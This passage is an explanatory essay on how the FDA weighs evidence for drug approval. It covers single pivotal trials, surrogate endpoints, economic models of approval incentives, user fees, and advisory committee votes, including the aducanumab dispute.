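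So k might be high for another hay fever pill and low for a drug against an untreatable cancer. The FDA follows this reasoning, though it doesn't use the algebra. For severe diseases with no good alternative, it accepts more uncertainty and may let a trial pass at a looser threshold than 2.5%. It reports that many patients with such diseases would rather have a medicine earlier and be less sure of it. Others would disagree, but the agency has to make one decision for all of them, and they can't tell from the word "approved" how it weighed the two mistakes.

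### One trial plus confirmatory evidence

In 1997 Congress changed the definition of substantial evidence so that the FDA could accept data from one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", if it judged them sufficient. Some months earlier, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026), the agency had published draft guidance on when one trial might be enough. In the final version, from 1998, the FDA said that in limited circumstances it might even rely on a single trial across many clinics with a very strong result, such as longer survival.

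A second trial is sometimes unethical or impractical. Once a sound trial has shown that a drug prevents many deaths, repeating it would mean withholding the drug from patients who might die without it. With a rare disease, there may be too few patients for two trials.

The strength of the confirmatory evidence is hard to judge. This evidence might come from trials of the same drug in a related disease, trials of similar drugs, laboratory work on how the drug acts, or records of how patients fare without treatment. To equal a second positive trial in the example above, it would have to be 36 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. A successful trial of the drug at another stage of the same cancer might come close.

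Laboratory and early clinical results are more doubtful as confirmation, because they are the reason the company took the drug into a pivotal trial. They have already helped raise its chances to one in ten, so using them again to confirm that the drug works would count them twice.

The FDA partly answers this objection in its 2026 draft. It would accept early evidence of this kind as confirmation if the trial was highly persuasive, and it says the 2.5% threshold may be too lax when there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work. A single trial with a threshold of 0.0625%, which is 2.5% of 2.5%, guards against chance as well as two ordinary trials do. It would need more patients to keep the same power, and it would not protect against a flaw in its own design.

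### Approval on a surrogate endpoint

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while investigators ran trials that measured survival. For serious diseases, it lets a company use a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory value, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". Because a laboratory value can change within weeks or months, the trial can be shorter and smaller.

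Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, cite the leukaemia drug imatinib as a success for surrogate endpoints. The FDA approved it in 2001 because patients' blood counts responded. American death rates from the disease later fell sharply as doctors adopted the drug, and in Sweden patients regained a normal life expectancy.

Other surrogates have misled doctors. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors expected fewer irregular beats to mean fewer deaths. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died on the two main drugs as on placebo.

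The agency points out that a drug with accelerated approval must still meet the substantial evidence standard, but the evidence only has to show that the drug improves the surrogate. Two good trials might make that 99% likely. If there is a 70% chance that the improvement reflects a real benefit (again an invented figure), the chance that patients benefit is about 69%. Further trials are supposed to show whether they do, but in the meantime doctors prescribe the drug as an approved one. The best-known dispute over such an approval was about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 because it cleared plaques from the brain.

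Surrogates are also common outside accelerated approval, because the FDA can grant an ordinary approval based on a surrogate it considers validated. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study in the medical journal JAMA of two decades of approvals of cancer drugs for adults, most of which were ordinary approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. An ordinary approval does not carry the same duty to confirm the benefit afterwards, so a patient might reasonably worry more about ordinary approvals based on surrogates than about accelerated ones.

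### One trial as the default

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced the one-trial default in February 2026. The Independent reported that about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs over the previous five years had been approved on a single study. Janet Woodcock, who had led the agency's drug centre for more than twenty years, thought the change made sense. She expected it to matter mainly for common diseases, because the agency was already approving drugs for cancer and rare diseases on one trial.

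Prasad and Makary accept the arithmetic. They calculate that a second trial cuts the false positives among 10,000 inert substances from 250 to 6. But they argue that companies no longer test inert substances, since researchers understand how a drug is meant to act and can check whether it does so in the body. They therefore think modern drug candidates belong in the lower rows of the table above, where one trial is nearly as good as two.

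They may be right about some drugs. But if researchers could generally predict this well which drugs work, most drugs that reach Phase 3 would pass, and most do not. Some fail because they are unsafe or because the company runs out of money, so the failure rate does not settle the question, but it gives little support to the idea that biology has made the second trial redundant. Imatinib gives little support to that idea either. Prasad and Makary write that with such a drug "you can see the effect from space", but many drugs for common diseases have modest effects that only a careful trial can detect.

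Prasad and Makary also argue that two trials with poor controls or dubious endpoints can mislead as easily as one, and that reviewers with a single trial to examine can hold it to a higher standard. The first point is sound and is again the problem of shared flaws, but it is a reason to demand better trials, and a second trial with a different design is one of the few ways to expose a flaw that reviewers have missed. They add that cheaper development could remove an excuse for high drug prices, but offer no evidence that companies would pass on the savings. They keep the right to ask for a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the endpoint is a surrogate.

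Deva Puranam, an industry adviser, objected in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* that the policy "creates space for outlier results to be mistaken for genuine breakthroughs". A drug with a modest effect often needs luck to pass a small trial, so trials that pass tend to overestimate the effect, and a second trial would correct the estimate. Puranam would accept one trial if it were larger and more diverse, or if the agency enforced follow-up studies. Dropping a trial also means the agency knows less about safety. If it halves the number of people who have taken the drug from 3,000 to 1,500, by the rule of three a harm could affect one in 500 people, rather than one in 1,000, and still go unseen.

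Other critics doubted that the agency would apply the policy evenly. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills called for consistent standards across all products in place of "political, personal and scientific whims". In the month of the announcement, Prasad's centre refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because it considered the comparison used in the trial inadequate. The agency reversed that decision a week later.

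The announcement appeared in a medical journal, not in an official guidance document. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the change. Prasad left at the end of April and Makary in May. According to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad's papers as lawmaker blasts 'shoot-from-the-hip' policymaking*, the acting head, Kyle Diamantas, then told a member of Congress that two earlier articles by the pair were not agency policy. The article about single trials was not one of those two, so companies did not know whether it was policy.

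The FDA published its revised draft guidance in June. It explains in the accompanying notice that it removed an earlier passage about one trial being the legal and scientific equivalent of two, because a company that relies on one trial must always supply confirmatory evidence as well. In the draft, the FDA describes how a company can succeed with one trial but, as Mondaq observes, does not explicitly endorse one trial as the default. Reviewers can still recommend a second trial.

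Comments closed on 22 September, and no final version seems to have appeared by late November. Around the start of December, the agency got its third leader of the year, also a temporary one, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. A company planning to rely on one trial can therefore point to the 1997 law, a nonbinding draft, and an article by two officials who have left.

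## Why the power to refuse makes an approval informative

A positive trial is stronger evidence that a drug works when a larger share of the drugs entering trials work. The FDA affects that share before it reads any application, because companies consider how likely the FDA is to approve a drug when they decide which drugs to test and submit.

Suppose testing a drug costs $100 million and approval is worth $500 million. If a company's chance of passing is p, its expected profit in millions of dollars is 500p − 100, which is positive only when p is above 20%. A company that knows its drug is useless has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck. It would spend $100 million for an expected return of $12.5 million, so it doesn't test the drug. A company with a working drug and a 90% chance of passing expects to make $350 million, so it runs the test.

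Patients benefit from this filter even though they never learn what the companies knew. Take the 1,000 candidate drugs again, of which 100 work. If all of them went into a trial, 80% of those that passed would work. Suppose instead that the makers of 600 of the 900 useless drugs have private reasons to expect failure and drop them. Ninety effective drugs and seven or eight useless ones then pass, so about 92% of the drugs that pass work. The trial is the same in both cases, so the extra confidence comes from knowing that a company was willing to bet $100 million on the result.

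The filter needs both the mandatory test and the veto. If the FDA required no tests, applying would cost little and the makers of useless drugs might as well try. A company whose drug failed its trial could sell it anyway if the FDA had no veto. Carpenter and Ezell add that a company usually has other drugs in development, and that new drugs tend to earn more than old ones. The company will need the agency's approval again, so it has a reason to behave well even when it could cheat without being caught.

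All this assumes that companies know something about their drugs that the agency does not. Companies do drop most of their drugs before seeking approval. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) uses reliable records on 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing, of which companies had submitted only 2,789, or one in six. But some of the others were still in development, and many had presumably failed in ways anyone could see, so the count doesn't show how much companies' private doubts contributed to their decisions to drop drugs.

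### Cheap, repeated and hidden tests

As trials get cheaper relative to the value of approval, they deter fewer people from testing drugs they expect to fail. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls a testing rule incentive-compatible if it discourages people who know their drug is a placebo from running a trial, and points out that the usual significance thresholds do not guarantee this. With a $10 million trial and a 5% threshold, testing a placebo is profitable on average once approval is worth more than $200 million.

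At a 2.5% threshold, approval has to be worth more than forty times the cost of a trial before testing a placebo is profitable on average. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) examined the FDA's rules this way, assuming that a Phase III trial costs $50 million. In an example where approval was worth fifty times the cost of testing, the makers of useless drugs chose to run trials. Trials may cost more than $50 million. An estimate based on company filings put the average at $291 million, though companies may not report their cheaper trials separately.

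Requiring a second trial makes it much less profitable to test a drug that doesn't work. With one $50 million trial, a company testing a placebo breaks even if approval is worth $2 billion, which a successful drug can earn in a year. If the company needs two positive trials and gives up when the first one fails, its chance of passing both is 0.0625%, and approval would have to be worth about $82 billion for it to break even. Prasad and Makary defend the one-trial default partly by arguing that companies no longer test inert substances. One reason not to test them is that it's unprofitable, and a one-trial rule makes it profitable more often, although the demand for confirmatory evidence would deter some companies.

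Letting companies repeat a cheap test does even more harm. Suppose that approval is worth $500 million, a trial costs $10 million, and a placebo has a 2.5% chance of passing. Each trial of a placebo brings in $12.5 million on average, so it is worth running, even after earlier failures. A company that can keep going until one trial succeeds, and submit only that one, will need forty trials on average. It will spend about $400 million and make a profit of $100 million. Since every placebo passes eventually, a positive trial from such a company is no evidence that the drug works. If each trial cost $100 million, the company would have no reason to keep trying, because every attempt would lose money on average.

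A company can also get many chances out of one trial. If the maker of a useless drug could measure twenty unrelated outcomes and report only a lucky one, it would have a 40% chance of success and an expected profit of $100 million, even on a $100 million trial. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) points out that costly data collection discourages this kind of fishing for results, but searching through data the company already has costs almost nothing. A company can also select patients who are likely to make its drug look good. In the laboratory experiment *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants who played researchers could use private information to select their samples and win an evaluator's approval. They selected samples much as theory predicted, and they always benefited from being able to do so.

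The FDA's main protection is that a company must apply to the agency before testing a new drug on people, so the agency learns of a trial before there is a result to hide. Carpenter and Ezell treat this early notice as a condition for approval regulation to work, and note that hospitals, research funders and outside statisticians also make secret trials difficult. Even so, a sponsor sometimes has Phase III records that the agency lacks.

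Some statisticians would instead vary how much a company gains from approval. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), the regulator uses the trial results to decide how widely a company may market its drug. If a company with a lucky but weak result could sell only to a small market, testing a placebo might never be worthwhile. The public would then have to understand degrees of approval, which is harder than understanding a yes or no.

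### The mistakes that get through

Carpenter and Ting model a company that knows more about its product than the agency does, but not everything. The product is one of two types, one more promising than the other, and only the company knows which it has. The company can run up to two experiments, and the success or failure of each is public. The experiments and the application both cost money, and the company can withdraw at any stage. The agency wants a better product than the company would be content to sell.

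Companies with promising products and early successes tend to apply first, while the others run more tests or drop out. The agency can keep the worst products away, but it can't distinguish those that barely meet its standard from those that fall just short. If it approved all of these borderline applications, every company with a weak product would apply. It therefore approves only some of them, and the risk of refusal deters some companies with weak products. As a result, it approves some products it would have refused if it had known their quality, and refuses some it would have approved. The expected quality of an approved product is often exactly the minimum the agency will accept.

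The model predicts that the agency's errors depend on company size, because further trials are relatively cheap for large companies. A small company with a weak product is tempted to skip them and apply early. The agency expects this and refuses more early applications from small companies, so it approves fewer of their bad products. After a long development the effect reverses, because the agency takes a small company's willingness to keep paying for trials as a sign of quality. It then accepts more small companies' applications and approves more bad products.

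Carpenter and Ting tested this on FDA approvals, treating later label changes and withdrawals in other countries as signs of a mistake. Among larger companies' drugs with long development times, mistakes became rarer as company experience rose. The evidence on drugs with short development times was much thinner, with a clear result only in a sample of 18 drugs. Label changes are also a doubtful sign of error. Half of the 196 drugs in that part of the study had a serious label change, and an agency might reasonably approve a drug and learn more about it later.

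### Confidence as a product of the veto

An approval system could help patients even if it did not improve the average drug. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, model a company and a regulator that disagree only about how good a product must be. To satisfy the regulator, the company runs more experiments than it otherwise would, which leaves everyone less uncertain about the product.

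They then model people who use one product at a time and learn about it from experience. Suppose a patient takes a mediocre blood pressure drug. Switching has drawbacks, and if she knows little about the alternatives, she will stay on her present drug for longer. If the alternatives have been through approval, she knows more about them and switches sooner to a better one. This holds even if she does not dislike risk. In this model, people may use more of a product because it was harder to bring to market, contrary to the common view that barriers to entry reduce consumption.

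*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, a 2009 draft of the article, cites a study which found that people consumed more of the regulated foods in American states that regulated food. This fits the model only loosely, because those states did not require approval in advance. The model also leaves out fraud and much of the cost of regulation, and it assumes that consumers learn what the company learns, which often doesn't happen in medicine. If people think the company is fooling the regulator or colluding with it, the gain in confidence disappears. A distrusted agency could still keep bad drugs off the market, but its approvals would be less useful to patients choosing a drug.

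### Who decides when testing stops

A veto can also be too strong. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a company that pays for research and profits from approval whether or not the drug is good. An evaluator, representing patients, gains from a good drug and loses from a bad one. Evidence arrives gradually, and both sides see it. The company abandons the drug if the probability that it works falls too low. The drug reaches the market if that probability rises to an upper standard, and the outcome depends on who sets that standard.

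In the early twentieth century, companies largely decided when to stop testing a drug, and doctors and patients could only accept or reject it on that evidence. A company with this control stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough for them to accept the drug. Suppose a bad approval does four times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, so doctors and patients will accept a drug that has an 80% chance of working. If research is free and 100 of 1,000 candidates work, the company can get 125 approved, of which 25 are useless. The harm from those 25 cancels out the benefit from the 100 that work, so patients gain nothing overall, even though every approval was reasonable on the evidence available.

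The second arrangement resembles the one under the 1938 act. The evaluator can send the company back for more evidence, as Kelsey did with Merrell. Because the company pays for the research, the evaluator asks for more evidence than the minimum that would justify approval. Companies foresee this and give up sooner on drugs with discouraging early results, including some that work.

Henry and Ottaviani associate the third arrangement with the 1962 law, under which the agency can commit itself to a standard before research starts. They find that it should promise to accept somewhat less evidence than it would later be tempted to demand, because companies will then persist with more drugs. Both the agency and the companies do better than they would without this commitment. By this reasoning, doubt about whether the FDA will accept one trial is harmful in itself, whatever the right number of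 trials is.

If research were free and delay harmless, a regulator that committed to a standard would make no mistakes of either kind. But trials are expensive and delay harms patients. A regulator that considers only patients ignores the cost of research and the company's gain from approval, so it may set a standard so high that companies abandon too many good drugs. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society would do better to let companies decide when to stop testing.

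That is a serious argument against a strong veto, but it depends on the model leaving out private knowledge and dishonest reporting. The company in the model starts with no private knowledge of its drug, so a veto can't screen out drugs the company already knows are ineffective. The company also reports its results truthfully, whereas Kelsey concluded that Merrell had not been forthright about nerve damage. An earlier version by Henry and Ottaviani (2014) did allow for withholding results. Even in the 2019 version, if the price of a drug is high, companies may run too many trials of unpromising drugs, and a regulator that counts the cost of research should then set a tougher standard to discourage them.

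### The harm that nobody can point to

When the FDA approves a bad drug, the victims can be identified because the drug is in their medical records. When it refuses or delays a good one, patients die of the disease they already had. Their families don't know that a drug would have saved them, and often nobody does, because the evidence that would have settled the question was never collected. Carpenter and Ting left wrongful refusals out of their statistics for this reason, and they think researchers can measure this kind of error better as delay. Most drugs that other countries approve eventually reach the United States, and good drugs that every country had refused would be almost impossible to identify.

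The harm from approving a bad drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one, which gives officials a reason to be too cautious. Kelsey received a medal for holding back a bad drug, but a reviewer who approves a good drug six months early can't expect one. Some of the harm from caution is even harder to see, because a company that expects a refusal may drop a good drug without ever applying.

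Far fewer new drugs reached the market after the 1962 law. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the benefits patients lost as a result outweighed the money they no longer wasted on useless drugs.

Other critics complained of a "drug lag", in which Americans waited for drugs that patients abroad already had. Their main example was beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload. William Wardell told Congress in 1979 that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, alprenolol, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. If he was right, far more Americans died from the delay than from thalidomide. Carpenter and Ting consider the claim plausible but point out that it wasn't based on a rigorous statistical method, and they knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted it.

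One reply to Peltzman is that a fall in the number of new drugs is a loss only if the missing drugs were worth having. Peltzman tried to account for this by inferring a drug's value from what people would pay for it once they had experience with it. But experience had not exposed the products that failed the Drug Efficacy Study, so demand is a poor guide to whether a drug works.

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff make a different objection in their 2009 draft, citing Peltzman's work as an example. A calculation that counts only safer or more effective drugs omits the value of the information that the veto forces companies to produce. Patients and doctors use that information whenever they choose between approved drugs. Peltzman's method could therefore understate the law's benefits, but the objection doesn't establish by how much. If the lost drugs were as valuable as he thought, only a large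 correction would reverse his conclusion.

In the 1980s people with AIDS made the harm from delayed approvals visible. They were identifiable people with a fatal disease, and they could name the drugs they were waiting for. They also had a strong case for accepting weaker evidence, since a useless drug may do a dying patient little harm and an effective one could save her. Accelerated approval was partly a response to this argument.

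### Fees and deadlines

Companies had their own reasons to want faster decisions. According to Carpenter and Ting, the FDA estimated in 1992 that a company could earn an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug was on the market. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, companies agreed to pay the agency an expected $300 million over five years, and the agency agreed to hire 600 more examiners. It also promised that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard new drugs within 12 months and 90% of priority drugs within six.

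In 2004 the fee for an application with clinical data was $573,500. A company selling $10 million of a drug a month would recover that fee by starting sales two days earlier. Approval times fell considerably after 1992, but the time companies spent on clinical trials did not.

A company pays the fee when it applies, before the agency decides, so the payment does not buy approval. The more reasonable worry is that the agency came to depend on money it received in exchange for speed. In Harvard Magazine, Carpenter attributes the flaws in drug review to legislation that tried to balance safety against prompt approval, not to greedy manufacturers or inept officials.

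Faster review might not lead to more bad approvals. In Carpenter and Ting's model, when applying costs more, an application is a more credible sign of quality, so the agency approves more applications, including more bad ones. Quicker review lowers the cost of applying, which should make the agency more sceptical. Their data supported this prediction only inconsistently.

Deadlines might also do harm by making reviewers hurry. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before their review deadlines were more likely than other drugs to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their numbers. Even if the association is real, haste may not be the cause, because reviewers take longest over difficult drugs, which are the most likely to have safety problems whenever the agency approves them. The fairest comparison is with drugs approved soon after a deadline, which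 were probably at least as difficult. If drugs approved just before the deadline did worse than those, haste would be a more likely cause.

Haste would also affect which drugs companies submit. If companies learned that the agency tended to approve doubtful applications as a deadline approached, more would submit doubtful drugs. In the example with a $100 million test and a $500 million prize, the maker of a useless drug would apply once its chance of approval rose above one in five.

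## What public advisory committee meetings add to the verdict

Patients cannot see whether the FDA's reviewers hurried or disagreed, but for some drugs, part of the argument takes place in public before the agency decides. An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts that discusses an application and usually votes on it, though the vote does not bind the FDA. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the agency lacked the staff to judge whether drugs worked. The panels that rated old drugs for the Drug Efficacy Study became the model for today's committees.

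### From the invitation to the vote

In 2023 the FDA had 34 standing advisory committees, 18 of them for human drugs. Its officials decide whether to call a meeting about a particular drug. Regulations from 1979 give priority to drugs whose benefits barely exceed their risks and to those that are the subject of major controversy, but the agency does not have to follow these priorities. Since 2007 it has had to send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or give the company a summary of its reasons for not doing so.

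Most committee members are physicians, researchers and statisticians, and a committee usually also includes consumer and patient representatives. The FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 drug meetings, which had a median of 15 voters. Temporary members can supply expertise in a rare disease, but choosing them also gives the agency some control over who votes on a given drug.

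Federal law generally bars people from advising on a decision in which they have a financial interest. The FDA can waive the rule when it needs someone's expertise, but it must publish the waiver, describe the interest and explain its reasons. Fewer than 1% of committee members took part under waivers between 2012 and 2018.

Committee members receive briefing papers two or three weeks before the meeting, and the public gets them at least 48 hours before. The company normally makes its case in one document, and the FDA's reviewers give their assessment in another. Very few patients will read either, but 48 hours is enough for a specialist or a reporter to find the main dispute.

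At the meeting, the company and the agency each present and answer the members' questions. There is usually an hour for members of the public who have signed up to speak. People can also send comments beforehand. For example, the committee on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was due to receive comments sent by 23 October, two weeks before it met (Alzforum, 2020).

FDA staff write the questions for the vote. The agency's guidance, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), recommends questions that are not leading and have few qualifications. It also recommends that members vote simultaneously, because people who vote in turn may follow those who voted before them. Someone then reads out each member's name and vote, and members can explain their choices.

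The agency then makes its own decision, which may take months. According to Daval and Kesselheim, the agency does not routinely explain why it called a committee, why it chose the questions or what it did with the advice.

### What a viewer can judge without statistics

Goldman's list of evidence for a novice includes agreement among experts, and a committee vote shows the novice how far they agree. The margin matters a great deal. Suppose each member judges a drug correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent (both assumptions are invented). Each vote against the drug then multiplies the odds that it should be refused by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each vote in favour divides them by the same amount. A 6–3 vote against the drug multiplies the odds by about 13, and a 10–1 vote by about 2,000.

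The real figures must be much lower, because members who have read the same papers and heard the same presentations can all make the same mistake. Simultaneous voting removes only one source of shared error. Still, a viewer who knows no statistics can reasonably treat a 10–1 vote as much stronger evidence than a 6–3 vote.

She can also watch whether objections get answers, which Goldman thought was the one thing a novice might learn from an argument she could not follow. In 2026 a committee considered deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA panel rejects Duchenne therapy over efficacy concerns* reports that the trial missed the main endpoint the company had set in advance. The company argued that a revised analysis showed a benefit. FDA reviewers held it to the original plan, several members thought the result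 depended too much on the choice of method, and the committee voted 9–3 against. A viewer could see, without understanding either analysis, that the company wanted its therapy judged by a new analysis after the planned one had failed.

Watching a meeting can also mislead people. On 30 April 2026 a cancer committee voted 6–3 against camizestrant, a breast cancer drug. McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, reports that members kept returning to the lack of evidence that patients lived longer, although the company and the FDA had both explained that the trial was not large enough to show this. A layperson might have thought the company was dodging the objection, but the members disagreed about whether delaying the cancer's progression was enough of a benefit. The acting chair thought the benefit was meaningful and voted yes.

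### How often the FDA follows the vote

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees, so watching their meetings tells the public something about its decisions. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015, including some about medical devices. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, and more often when the members were divided. In three quarters of these disagreements, the agency was stricter than the committee.

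Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, seem to have found the opposite. They collected 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and could compare the committee's vote with the FDA's action in 298 of them. The vote and the action agreed 88% of the time. When they differed, the FDA was usually more lenient than the committee.

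Most of the difference comes from when the researchers checked. Zhang and colleagues limited their follow-up to a year, while the main figures from Daval and colleagues run to November 2022. Their results for new drugs show how much this matters:

| When checked | Approved after a positive vote | Not approved after a negative vote |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
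| November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The second row leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a later vote on the same drug.) After one year, the FDA had gone against 30 votes. In 22 of those cases (73%, almost the same share as in the earlier study), it had not approved a drug that the committee supported. The agency later approved most of those drugs, and a third of the drugs that committees had voted against. Approval came a median of 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

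A negative vote often means "not yet", and many of the later approvals may have been based on new evidence. But the FDA approved 20 drugs after a negative vote without calling the advisers back, so the public never heard whether any new evidence had persuaded them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of the research, attributes the lack of second meetings to a wish to avoid outside scrutiny. The agency may also have thought another meeting unnecessary, and the counts don't show which motive it had.

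A high rate of agreement between the FDA and its advisers does not prove that the FDA listens to them. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the agency, that they may simply predict its decision, or that the agency may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants. The advisers did vote against 30% of the new drugs they considered, but the agency tends to call committees for difficult drugs, which ought to attract more opposition.

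The FDA seemed to follow its advisory committees less often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the FDA went against the committee's vote after three of seven meetings, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. The FDA approved two drugs that committees had opposed and rejected one that a committee had supported. Seven meetings are too few to show a change of policy. If the true rate had stayed at 16%, three or more such disagreements would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. The figures also come from a note to the bank's investors, which was not peer reviewed.

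### Aducanumab

The most damaging disagreement concerned aducanumab, a plaque-clearing Alzheimer's drug. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. Biogen later analysed more of the data and found that in EMERGE, but not in ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined somewhat more slowly than those on placebo.

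The committee met on 6 November 2020. This time Biogen and the FDA had written a combined briefing document, which made it harder for outsiders to see where the FDA's judgment differed from Biogen's. The document did include a dissent from the FDA's statistical reviewer, who did not think the evidence showed that the drug worked.

The agency put four questions to a vote. Alzheimer's News Today's *FDA Committee Votes Do Not Support Aducanumab as Effective Treatment* reproduces the first, which was whether EMERGE provided strong evidence of effectiveness when "viewed independently and without regard for" ENGAGE. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. To answer, the experts had to set aside a failed trial of the same design, which is what a company would want. Another question was whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked, given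 everything else they had seen. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

According to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020), panel members also accused the FDA of bias in presenting the analyses. Even a viewer who could not follow the statistics would have noticed that the experts were arguing with the regulator as well as the company.

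On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway. It granted accelerated approval because it judged that clearing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients. The same day Billy Dunn, the official responsible for neurological drugs, sent the committee's chair a memo, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, thanking the members for their "candid discussion and feedback".

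The committee had not voted on the reasoning the agency used. The closest question concerned the drug's effect on the disease process in the brain. According to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*, five members voted yes and six were uncertain. The FDA had seven months to ask the committee whether removing plaques helps patients, which was the main scientific dispute about the drug. This weakens the defense that the agency answered a different question from the one it put to its advisers.

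Three members resigned within days. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the count of 298 votes. He is not a neutral observer of how the FDA treats its advisers, but the count uses public records that others can check.

In December 2022, after an eighteen-month investigation, the staff of two U.S. House committees reported that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on the briefing document, and had not properly recorded all of their contacts. The agency had considered an ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review. The drug's original label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages.

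The drug sold poorly. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year, many doctors and hospitals declined to use it, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would abandon the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so nobody will learn from that trial whether the committee was right.

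### Whether the public dissent did harm

Few people outside medicine seem to have followed the dispute. *Knowledge and Attitudes Concerning Aducanumab Among Older Americans After FDA Approval* (Zissimopoulos, Jacobson and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,035 Americans aged 55 and over, conducted in July and August 2021, while the approval was still in the news. It included six true-or-false questions about the drug, one of them on whether the FDA's expert panel had endorsed it. The median number of correct answers was zero, and about one person in ten got three or more right. Guessing would have produced three on average, so most people presumably didn't offer an answer.

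About 42% nevertheless agreed that aducanumab was a major breakthrough, 7% disagreed, and the rest took no position. Some of those who agreed may have inferred this from the approval, though the survey had no question about their reasons. Only 23% said they would want the drug if they had Alzheimer's.

Daval and Kesselheim think that overruling advisers without a good explanation can badly damage the agency's reputation, and that the aducanumab dispute cast doubt on its later decisions on Alzheimer's drugs. The survey can't test this because the researchers didn't measure trust in the FDA and questioned people only once. But the vote itself probably didn't change many older people's minds, since so few of those surveyed knew about it.

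Even if the dispute did reduce trust, that alone would not be a reason to hold such meetings in private. If the same experts had objected in private, patients would have seen only the word "approved". Because the experts objected in public, doctors, insurers and reporters could tell that this approval rested on weaker support than most. Many of them acted on it, which gave some protection even to patients who had never heard of the committee.

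A well-informed person had strong reason to doubt the approval of aducanumab, some reason to doubt the office that had handled it, and little reason to doubt the FDA's approval of a blood pressure drug that had passed two large trials. Between 2010 and 2021, the agency approved a median of one new drug a year after a negative vote, according to *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*, so approvals like aducanumab's were unusual. A public meeting supplies the evidence for this more careful judgment, but people who hear only that experts resigned in protest may come to distrust every drug approval.

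### Members with something at stake

A committee's agreement with a company is less convincing if the company pays the committee's members. The issue became notorious after the February 2005 meeting on painkillers such as Vioxx, where several voters had ties to the manufacturers. Daval and Kesselheim review the research on whether such ties affect votes and find mixed results.

An early study of meetings from 2001 to 2004 found a weak association between members' financial ties and their votes, which did not change any outcome. A larger study of meetings from 1997 to 2011 found that members with financial ties only to the company under review were more likely to vote for its drug. Members who also had ties to its competitors voted much like those with no ties. That pattern makes sense if experts who work with many companies are in demand, while an expert who works with only one has more reason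 to please it.

In a third study, members with conflicts of interest voted for approval 65.3% of the time, and members without them 62.3%. A member's role made more difference than conflicts did. Compared with independent experts, consumer representatives had 25 to 30% lower odds of voting for approval, and patient representatives had 26 to 54% higher odds. Patients with a serious disease may well accept more risk for a chance of benefit, so the patient representatives' votes are not evidence of bias.

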